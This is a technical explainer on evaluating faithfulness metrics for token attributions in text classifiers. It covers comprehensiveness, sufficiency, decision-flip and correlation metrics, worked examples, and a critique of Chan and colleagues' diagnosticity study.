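# How Faithfulness Metrics for Text Classifier Attributions Are Themselves Evaluated

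## Token attributions and the missing answer key

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can compute with. It then outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

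A text classifier performs millions of arithmetic operations between the embeddings and the probabilities, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from them. A token attribution is an attempt to summarize those reasons as a list of scores, one per input token, for how much each token contributed to the prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the text. If a classifier labels the review "a sometimes tedious film" as negative, most readers would expect "tedious" to be the main reason. The scores are meant to show whether the model actually relied on that word, regardless of what readers expect.

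### How attribution methods produce scores

An attribution method is a procedure that produces token attributions. The simplest is occlusion, also called word omission or leave-one-out, which deletes one token, runs the model again, and scores the token by how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It needs one extra run of the model per token. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the idea on images, covering parts of a picture to find which ones mattered for the classification. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied it to words, but measured the probability of the correct class instead of the predicted one. Scores can be negative. In the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 because erasing it moved the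 model towards the correct class.

Occlusion tests each word with the rest of the sentence intact. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead removes words in random combinations to make many altered copies of the text, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the word scores. The method therefore assumes that the classifier behaves roughly linearly on texts close to the original, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where it does not, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

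SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the payout. Start with no tokens known, add them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when token i arrives. The size of that move depends on which tokens came before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Written over subsets S of the other tokens, with n tokens in all and f(S) for the model's expected output when only the tokens in S are known, the score is

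φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and its average output when no tokens are known. Computing them in full requires every subset of the tokens, and the number of subsets doubles with each added token, from 512 for nine tokens to over a billion for thirty. Practical versions therefore estimate the scores. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear model to inputs with some tokens blanked out, much as LIME does, but uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

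The other common family uses gradients and removes nothing from the input. A saliency gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to the input, or the rate at which the score changes when the input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for the pixels of an image in a single backward pass. For text, one differentiates with respect to the embedding and then reduces each token's derivatives to one number, usually their mean or the length of the vector they form.

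Gradients can miss words that clearly matter to a prediction. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) gives the example "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but its gradients assigned no importance to "I hate the movie" and all of it to the second clause. Given the second clause alone, the same network labelled it positive with high confidence, so the first clause must have driven the negative prediction.

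Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this sort of thing can happen. Take a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, although x is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, an embedding of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

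IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to F at the input minus F at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough.

The methods can disagree even about a function that anyone can check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the minimum of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where the first number is always smaller, and gives that number all the credit. Shapley values give each number one half, because the minimum rises only when the second number is added, and each number comes second in half of the orderings. Occlusion gives each number a full 1, since setting either to zero brings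 the output down to zero. The paper describes the choice between the first two answers as somewhat subjective, and that seems right. Integrated gradients is provably the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and treats interchangeable variables alike, while Shapley values are provably the only scores of their additive form that meet Lundberg and Lee's conditions. The methods disagree here because "contributed" has more than one reasonable meaning, and the same ambiguity applies to neural networks, which are also harder to inspect.

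### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attributions can be judged on two qualities that earlier work often conflated, and which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge is probably worse off than with one that looks like nonsense, because the judge would be wary of nonsense.

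Testing whether explanations help people does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights carried no information about which tokens the model used. Lundberg and Lee cite user studies of agreement with human intuition as support for SHAP, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that conflate such agreement with faithfulness.

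They conclude from this that human judgement of the explanations should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels supplied by people should also be excluded, since a good method has to explain wrong predictions as accurately as right ones. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation compresses the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input.

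### Why human highlights cannot serve as the key

The rule excludes the obvious answer key, which is human annotation of the words that justify a label. Some datasets include such annotations. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, has sentiment ratings for individual words as well as whole sentences, and several papers have scored attribution methods by how well their output matches those ratings.

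A classifier may rely on words that no person would mark as evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so it predicted the class well despite having nothing to do with religion. If LIME had highlighted religious vocabulary instead, its explanation would have matched a human annotator's choices better but described the classifier less accurately. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) mentions a less extreme case, in which models that classify arguments tend to rely on topic vocabulary rather than on how the arguments are built.

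Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, measured this kind of mismatch on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset whose items each contain a document, a question and a set of answer options. They trained a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, with the questions included, and it reached 65.7% accuracy on the development set. They then replaced every question with an empty string and reran the model without retraining it. It kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had picked at random among the four options. The share was 68.4% among items it had first answered correctly and 55.4% among those it had got wrong. On most of the items where the answer stayed the same, the probability of the chosen option fell by less than 0.1.

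A person asked to highlight the basis for an answer would surely include the question. But if the model hardly used the question, a faithful attribution would give its tokens scores near zero, and so would be rated lower when compared with human highlights.

The experiment has weaknesses. In the sample item that Ju and colleagues print, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so anyone can guess that the missing question is about somebody's attitude. They did not test people on items with the question removed, so the contrast with human readers is an assumption, though a plausible one. And an answer that stays the same without the question does not prove that the model ignored the question when it was present, since the model may have had two ways to reach the same option. Still, the argument needs only a good number of items on which the model and a person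 would rely on different words, and it would be surprising if 64.0% contained none.

Agreement with human highlights is some evidence that an attribution is faithful. Occlusion and gradient methods have no access to those highlights, so when their scores match them, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge, the match probably comes from the model. Disagreement cannot be interpreted, because the attribution may misrepresent the model, or the model may rely on different words from those the annotator highlighted. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, therefore report agreement with human highlights and faithfulness separately, and value agreement mainly because users should find such explanations easier to follow.

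### One sentence, two opposite rankings

Without human judgments, the evidence for faithfulness has to come from the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter most, and such a claim can be tested. If it is right, removing the highest-scoring words should weaken the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Most faithfulness metrics are variations on these two tests. Because the tests run automatically, without annotators, one might hope that they would produce a ranking of attribution methods on which everyone could agree.

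*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) includes an example in which two metrics rank four attribution methods. Each method scored the tokens in "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" for the same prediction by a convolutional network trained on SST. The first metric, sufficiency, is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when only the top-ranked tokens remain. The second, the fraction-of-tokens decision flip, is the smallest share of top-ranked tokens whose removal changes the predicted class. Lower values are better for both metrics, and 1 is the best rank in the table.

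| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (word omission) | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency gradient | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME ranks last on one metric and first on the other, and occlusion does the reverse. Someone could therefore show LIME to be either the most or the least faithful method by choosing the metric.

The two rankings are compatible as measurements, because a few words may be necessary to a prediction without being enough to produce it. They conflict when researchers treat both numbers as measures of the attribution's faithfulness, as researchers mostly have. A single nine-word sentence can show that such a reversal happens, but not how often.

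Faithfulness metrics seem to disagree often. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and a method ranked at the top by one metric was often ranked at the bottom by another. The taxonomy recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it gives readers no way to decide which metric to believe. The conflict between these criteria remains unresolved and is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

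### Evaluating a metric without the true reasoning

The usual way to check a measuring procedure is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. An ordinary trained classifier offers no such cases, because the model's reasoning is what the attribution tries to recover. Suppose that an attribution ranks "amazingly" as the most important word, but removing it barely changes the prediction. The attribution may be wrong, the model may respond oddly to a sentence with a missing word because it saw few like that in training, or the model may have learned a peculiar rule that explains the result. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated these possibilities, so they turned to axioms. The example of the minimum suggests that axioms do not establish the correct attribution either.

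Evaluating a metric therefore means something weaker than checking it against the truth. One option is to examine the metric's assumptions, such as that a model treats a sentence with missing words much as it treats a whole one. Another is to train a model on data with an artificial cue, so that the tokens it relies on are known in advance. Chan and colleagues instead looked for pairs of attributions in which one is very probably more faithful than the other, even if nobody knows how faithful either is. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful attribution in such a pair as better. They acknowledge that this is circular, because nobody can guarantee which attribution is more faithful while the way to measure faithfulness is still in dispute. So they paired the output of a real attribution method with random scores and assumed that the real method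 would nearly always be closer to what the model did.

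## Six metrics that remove words and watch the prediction

Chan and colleagues compared six metrics that test an attribution by removing words. The metrics share the principle that changing an important feature should change the prediction a lot, which Zhou and Shah (2022) state in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They differ in which tokens they remove together and in whether they measure changes in class or in probability.

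### Definitions

A text x has n tokens, numbered from highest score to lowest as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The k highest-scoring tokens are top(k), and x ∖ top(k) is the text without them. The model's predicted class is c(x), and p(·) is the probability of the class it predicted for the full text, even when it would label the shortened text differently.

Decision flip by the most informative token (DFMIT), which comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras, removes only the top token:

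DFMIT = 1 if c(x ∖ top(1)) ≠ c(x), and 0 otherwise

A value of 1 counts as faithful. The fraction-of-tokens decision flip (DFFOT), one of the two metrics that disagreed about the "cop story" sentence, comes from Serrano and Smith. As a formula,

DFFOT = the smallest k/n for which c(x ∖ top(k)) ≠ c(x), or 1 if no k changes the class

Lower is better, because a good ranking should reach the decisive words early.

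Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use probabilities instead of classes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting evidence, introduced both. Comprehensiveness is the counterpart of sufficiency: it removes the top-ranked tokens instead of keeping them, and again measures how far the probability falls. Chan and colleagues average the result over a set B of five cut-offs, namely the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens:

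COMP = (1/|B|) Σ_{q∈B} [ p(x) − p(x ∖ top(q%)) ]

SUFF = (1/|B|) Σ_{q∈B} [ p(x) − p(top(q%)) ]

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, and both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident in its prediction after the words that supposedly drove it were removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

The last two metrics are correlations, which Chan and colleagues take from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a paper on an explainability toolkit called AIX360. Let u be the list of attribution scores in descending order, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists follow a straight-line relationship. Then

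CORR = −ρ( u, [p(x ∖ x₁), p(x ∖ x₂), …, p(x ∖ xₙ)] )

MONO = ρ( u, [p(x), p(x ∖ top(1)), …, p(x ∖ top(n−1))] )

CORR is the correlation between each token's importance and the output probability when only that token is removed. It has a minus sign because removing an important token should leave a low probability. Chan and colleagues' wording suggests that the removals accumulate, but their formula removes single tokens, and the calculations below follow the formula. MONO, or monotonicity, removes tokens cumulatively, starting with the most important. In reverse order, its probabilities start with the least important token alone and should rise as more important tokens are added until the text is complete. Higher is better for both metrics.

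### Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve

Comprehensiveness is a version of an older measure from image classification. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) tested heat maps by replacing small square regions of a picture with random values, starting with the region that the heat map ranked highest. Plotting the classifier's output after each replacement gives a perturbation curve, which starts at the original output and falls quickly if the ranking is good. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average gap between the starting level and the curve. For text, with L removals,

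AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ p(x) − p(x ∖ top(k)) ]

Zhou and Shah define comprehensiveness this way, removing one token at a time until none are left. DeYoung and colleagues first proposed a single cut-off for each dataset, the average length of the evidence people had marked. Because that choice is somewhat arbitrary, they also proposed the averaged version, which they call AOPC. They used percentages because the average text length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another, so removing a fixed number of tokens would have very different effects.

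Small differences in convention make published values hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues count the unaltered text as an extra step with a drop of zero, so they divide the sum of five drops by six. Chan and colleagues divide the same sum by five, which makes their values 1.2 times as large but does not change which attribution scores best. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) uses the name AOPC for a different quantity, the drop at one cut-off averaged over all the texts in a dataset. It reports the score once with the words deleted and once with padding in their place, because the removal operator can change the result.

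### A worked example

An invented classifier starts with a 0.5 probability of "positive", adds 0.4 if the text contains "great", "superb" or both, and subtracts 0.1 if it contains "slow". It gives the input "great superb slow film" a probability of 0.8 and labels it "positive". Without "slow", the probability would be 0.9. A text with neither word of praise gets 0.4 if it contains "slow" and 0.5 if it doesn't. The word "film" has no effect.

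Now compare three attributions, each of which gives its tokens the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order:

- Ranking A: great, superb, film, slow
- Ranking B: great, film, superb, slow
- Ranking C: great, superb, slow, film

Ranking A fits the classifier. Ranking B places "film", which has no effect on the prediction, above "superb". Ranking C places "slow", which counts against the prediction, above "film". Cut-offs of one and two tokens replace the percentages for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

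| Metric | Better | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMIT | higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DFFOT | lower | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sufficiency | lower | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| CORR | higher | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| MONO | higher | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Comprehensiveness separates A from B at the second removal. Removing "great" changes nothing under either ranking because "superb" is still there. Ranking A then removes "superb" and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the average of the two drops, 0 and 0.4, is 0.2. Ranking B removes "film" instead, and the probability stays at 0.8. DFFOT records when the predicted class changes, which is after two of the four tokens are removed under A and after three under B. For MONO, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 under A and 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 under B, and A's list follows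 the evenly spaced scores more closely.

Sufficiency is the same for all three rankings. The word "great" alone gets 0.9, higher than the full text's 0.8 because "slow" is missing, and adding "superb" or "film" leaves it at 0.9. DFMIT is zero for all three because removing "great" never changes the class. CORR cannot distinguish A from B because removing "great", "superb" or "film" alone leaves the probability at 0.8. Only removing "slow" changes it, and both A and B rank that word last.

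Only CORR and MONO penalize ranking C, because the other metrics never reach the bottom two tokens. DFFOT has already stopped by then, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no cut-offs that far down the ranking. Zhou and Shah's version of comprehensiveness, which continues until the text is empty, would give 0.22 to A, 0.20 to C and 0.14 to B. Stopping at half the text takes fewer runs of the model but leaves the order of the lower half of the ranking untested.

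### Redundant evidence

Most of the trouble in this example arises because "great" and "superb" can each support the prediction without the other. Real reviews often contain such repetition. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives may leave the prediction unchanged. DFMIT is then zero for every possible attribution, including a perfect one. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that, for the attribution methods they considered recent, removing the top-ranked token changed the class in at most 14% of cases.

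Redundancy is a worse problem for CORR, which can give a high score to an attribution because it misses the evidence. Occlusion would give "great", "superb" and "film" zero each and "slow" −0.1. These scores match the effects of the single removals exactly, so CORR is 1. Shapley values, with missing tokens treated as deleted, would be 0.2 each for "great" and "superb", 0 for "film" and −0.1 for "slow". They seem to describe the classifier much better, but their CORR is only 0.78.

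Zhou and Shah point out that occlusion always gets the best possible score on a version of CORR that compares ranks, because the metric and the method perform the same calculation. They claim the same for DFMIT, reasoning that the token with the largest individual drop is the most likely to change the class. That is right with two classes, but with three or more, a smaller drop can change the class if all the lost probability goes to one other class. For example, if the probabilities start at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, a removal that changes them to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 keeps the predicted class, while one that changes them to 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21 does not.

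Comprehensiveness handles redundancy better if the cut-offs remove enough words. Suppose the classifier needs only one of the three adjectives in Zhou and Shah's seven-word sentence. The first four cut-offs remove at most 20% of the words, which is two words even when rounded up, so only the 50% cut-off can remove all three adjectives. A perfect ranking therefore gets credit at just one of the five cut-offs. Its score will look low beside that of a text whose prediction depends on a single word, although both attributions are equally good. Comparing attributions of the same text avoids this problem.

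Sufficiency cannot show whether an attribution found all the evidence, because once "great" is ranked first, the remaining words can be ranked wrongly without hurting the score. This is a problem because a token attribution scores every token rather than supplying just one adequate reason. A reader who sees "superb" marked as unimportant will draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

### Class boundaries and the size of the scores

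Like redundancy, the model's prediction when little text is left can keep DFFOT from distinguishing between attributions. Chan and colleagues note that a change of class is less likely if the model gives an empty text the same label as the full one. If the invented classifier starts from 0.7 instead of 0.5, and praise adds 0.3 instead of 0.4, the full text gets 0.9 and the text without any praise still gets 0.6. No removal changes the class, so DFFOT is 1 for every ranking. Comprehensiveness still separates ranking A, at 0.15, from ranking B, at 0.

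DFMIT, DFFOT, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only how an attribution ranks the tokens. An attribution could give "great" a score of 100 instead of 4, and all four values would stay the same. These metrics therefore cannot test properties of some attribution methods that depend on the size of the scores, such as whether SHAP's scores add up as they should.

CORR and MONO, as Chan and colleagues define them, do depend on the sizes of the scores. Raising the score of "great" to 100 in ranking A lowers MONO from 0.89 to 0.59. It is hard to see why this should count as so large a loss of faithfulness, since Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the definition of an attribution doesn't imply a straight-line relationship when removals accumulate. Zhou and Shah use rank-based versions of both correlations, so their results may not match Chan and colleagues' on this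 point. CORR can also be undefined. On the input "great superb film", removing any one token leaves the probability at 0.9, and correlation can't be computed with a constant list.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Papers often report comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces conflicts between the two metrics to an ambiguity in the explanation. Highlighting a set of words can mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests.

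The paper proves that the two can rank explanations in opposite orders even for a well-behaved model. Its example has four features and a score that never falls when a feature is added. Rescaled so that the full input has probability 1, the relevant values are these:

| Highlighted features | Probability with only these kept | Probability with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
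| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency because keeping them preserves more of the probability, while features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers it more. The two metrics would still disagree no matter how much data was added.

The same reversal appears in DeYoung and colleagues' own results, averaged over whole datasets. They compared gradients with attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but worse sufficiency on five. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, while sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.112 and 0.097. Several of these gaps are small, and the published table gives no margins of error, so some of the five reversals may be noise. On e-SNLI, a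 dataset of sentence pairs, attention had better comprehensiveness than random scores (0.105 against 0.081) but worse sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

### Deletion metrics in 2025 and 2026

These tests were standard by 2022. Zhou and Shah described comprehensiveness and sufficiency as by far the most widely used metrics, and *Generating Hierarchical Explanations* said much the same of AOPC. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC, and insertion and deletion curves as the common tests, but argues that they can compare methods unfairly when the methods' scores lead to different amounts of text being removed.

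Researchers still use these metrics on classifiers. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies two tests to a model that detects dementia from language. The first masks the words with high attribution scores and measures how far the predicted probability of dementia falls. The second starts from the masked text, restores the words and measures how far the probability rises. If both tests use the same words, as the definitions suggest, they measure the same difference, so their agreement adds no evidence. An independent insertion test would have to start from a text with the other words removed too, as sufficiency does.

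*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test whether explanations stay faithful after engineers remove attention layers from a large language model to make it smaller. Its cut-offs are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens, so its averages are not comparable with those from DeYoung and colleagues' cut-offs. It uses LIME and Kernel SHAP partly because, citing DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, it says such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests. The evidence for choosing these methods therefore came from the same two metrics that the paper then applied.

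Explaining text that a language model has written requires one change to the metrics, since a response consists of many tokens and has no single predicted class. The usual solution is to hold the original response fixed, remove parts of the prompt, and measure how much less probable the response becomes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, uses

f(X) = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

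where X is the input, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the original response. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Averaging in this way stops long responses from scoring near zero simply because they are long. The paper also forces each deletion curve to go only downwards, by replacing every value with the lowest one so far. If removing more of the input makes the response probable again, the metric ignores the recovery.

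*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds the response fixed and reports comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalized form of AOPC for six language models, though on only seven prompts. It also reports infidelity, which tests whether the sizes of the attribution scores predict the changes in output.

Some of this work removes whole sentences, which takes less computation than removing tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method for tracing how a prompt influences a final answer through the intermediate text that the model writes. To test the method, Walker and Ewetz replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measure the area under the resulting probability curve. A low area corresponds to a high AOPC. The method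 beat the existing approach in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic word problems, and they conclude from such results that it better captures the model's causal reasoning.

They also added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and measured how evenly an attribution covered the original sentences. Their method won 17 of 20 comparisons on this test. The coverage and deletion results do not always agree. With integrated gradients on the larger Llama 3 model, coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151, while both deletion scores improved. The coverage test assumes that the model relies about equally on every original sentence, so it does not establish which sentences the model actually used either. But the conclusion about causal reasoning depends mostly on the deletion test.

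Companies that sell access to closed models might not reveal any probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) therefore give the model a shortened prompt, let it write a new response, and measure how much of the original target text remains. They call the result generative sufficiency when the prompt contains only the selected sentences and generative comprehensiveness when it contains all the others. Because both metrics measure what remains instead of what was lost, the usual directions are reversed. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, and the overall score is the difference between them.

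## Diagnosticity and computational cost

Chan and colleagues describe two main uses for faithfulness metrics. Researchers average a metric over a dataset to compare attribution methods, and a company running a classifier could use one to flag individual attributions that misrepresent the model. Both uses need a metric that separates good attributions from bad ones without too much computation. They rate the six metrics on their diagnosticity and on how many forward passes (runs of the model on one input) they need.

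### The definition and its error bound

Let u and v be two attributions for the same prediction, and let F be a metric. F "prefers" u to v if u gets the better score . Diagnosticity is then a conditional probability:

D(F) = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v )

A metric that always gave the more faithful attribution the better score would have a diagnosticity of 1. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5.

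Because nobody can be certain which attribution in a pair is more faithful, Chan and colleagues relax the condition so that u only has to be very likely to be the more faithful one. If ε is the uncertainty they are willing to accept, the relaxed version is

D_ε(F) = P( F prefers u to v | P(u is more faithful than v) > 1 − ε )

They prove that D_ε(F) and D(F) differ by less than ε. Call a pair wrongly labelled if u is not in fact the more faithful attribution. Let δ be the share of such pairs, which is below ε, and let r be the probability that F prefers u in them. Splitting the pairs into those with right and wrong labels gives

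D_ε(F) = (1 − δ) D(F) + δ r

and subtracting D(F) from both sides gives

D_ε(F) − D(F) = δ ( r − D(F) )

Both r and D(F) are probabilities, so the difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and the right-hand side lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose that up to 5% of the labels are wrong and that a metric prefers u in 76.7% of pairs. Its diagnosticity then lies between 71.7% and 81.7%, a wide range compared with the gaps between the best metrics in the study, which are about three points or less. The range narrows if F is equally good at recognizing the more faithful attribution whether it is u or v, and there are no ties, because r then equals 1 − D(F). With exactly 5% of the labels wrong, a measured 76.7% would correspond to a diagnosticity of 79.7%. Wrong labels would then pull every metric towards 50% in the same way, so they would not change the order of the metrics.

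The theorem bounds the error from wrong labels, but it does not account for pairs that are too easy to tell apart. The first equation takes the success rate on the correctly labelled pairs in the sample to be D(F), which holds only if those pairs are as hard to tell apart as pairs in general. If they are easier, the measured diagnosticity can be too high by much more than ε.

### Building the golden set

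A golden set is a collection of independently drawn pairs that meet the relaxed condition. Chan and colleagues built one for each combination of dataset and model by repeating these steps 8,000 times:

1. Draw a text at random from the test set, together with the model's prediction for it.
2. Draw one of six attribution variants at random, and use it to compute u.
3. Create v by giving every token a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
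4. Add the pair (u, v) to the set.

The estimate of a metric's diagnosticity is the fraction of the 8,000 pairs in which the metric prefers u.

The six variants are LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of the saliency gradient and integrated gradients. One version uses the mean of a token's values, and the other uses the length of the vector. Because every variant is equally likely, about two thirds of the pairs come from gradient-based methods and about a sixth each from LIME and occlusion.

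The argument for a small ε is that real methods derive their scores from the model's behaviour, whereas random scores do not. Chan and colleagues did not measure ε and describe it only as "presumably small". Using information from the model does not guarantee a better result on every text. For example, random scores could easily do better than the gradients that ignored "I hate the movie".

The golden sets are also less varied than their size suggests. SST has 1,821 test sentences, so 8,000 draws use each one more than four times on average. The draws are independent, but the result still depends on how typical those 1,821 sentences are.

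### Setting and results

The study uses three English datasets. SST and IMDB both use the labels positive and negative, and IMDB consists of whole film reviews. AG News contains short news items on four topics. Texts average 20.3 tokens in SST, 47.7 in AG News and 193.1 in IMDB.

Chan and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of three datasets. One was BERT-base, which represents each token using all the other tokens in the text. The other was a convolutional network (CNN) with a single layer of 256 filters, each covering three neighbouring words. BERT had the higher macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, on all three datasets. Its scores ranged from 0.917 to 0.946, and the CNN's from 0.804 to 0.919.

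The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric in percent.

| Metric | BERT: SST | BERT: IMDB | BERT: AG | BERT: average | CNN: SST | CNN: IMDB | CNN: AG | CNN: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| MONO | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
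| DFFOT | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| CORR | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| DFMIT | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

Comprehensiveness has the highest average diagnosticity for both models, and on BERT it beats sufficiency on every dataset. Chan and colleagues attribute this to how BERT mixes information between tokens, since removing the important words changes the representations of all the remaining words. They did not test this explanation, and the CNN results only partly support it. The CNN mixes less, so one might expect sufficiency to do better there, and it does lead on both film-review datasets. But on AG News, comprehensiveness leads by 3.8 points with either model.

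MONO did better than its averages suggest. It has the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and model, and comprehensiveness has the highest in the other three. Sufficiency's average is only 0.3 points above MONO's on each model. The published results have no margins of error, but with 8,000 pairs per dataset, the standard error of an average over three datasets is about 0.3 points, so the results don't show that sufficiency is more diagnostic than MONO.

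Chan and colleagues also write that DFMIT and DFFOT have the lowest and second-lowest averages. This is true for the CNN and for the two models combined, but on BERT, CORR is second lowest, at 66.9% to DFFOT's 67.6%. The difference comes from IMDB, where DFFOT is four points ahead of CORR. On the other two datasets, DFFOT is slightly behind. CORR may fall behind on IMDB because removing a single word from a long review changes the probability very little, which leaves CORR with hardly any signal.

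CORR's figures may also be inflated. About a sixth of the pairs contain occlusion scores, which get a perfect CORR if the metric and the method remove words in the same way. CORR would then almost always succeed on these pairs, and its success rate on the other BERT pairs would be only about 60%.

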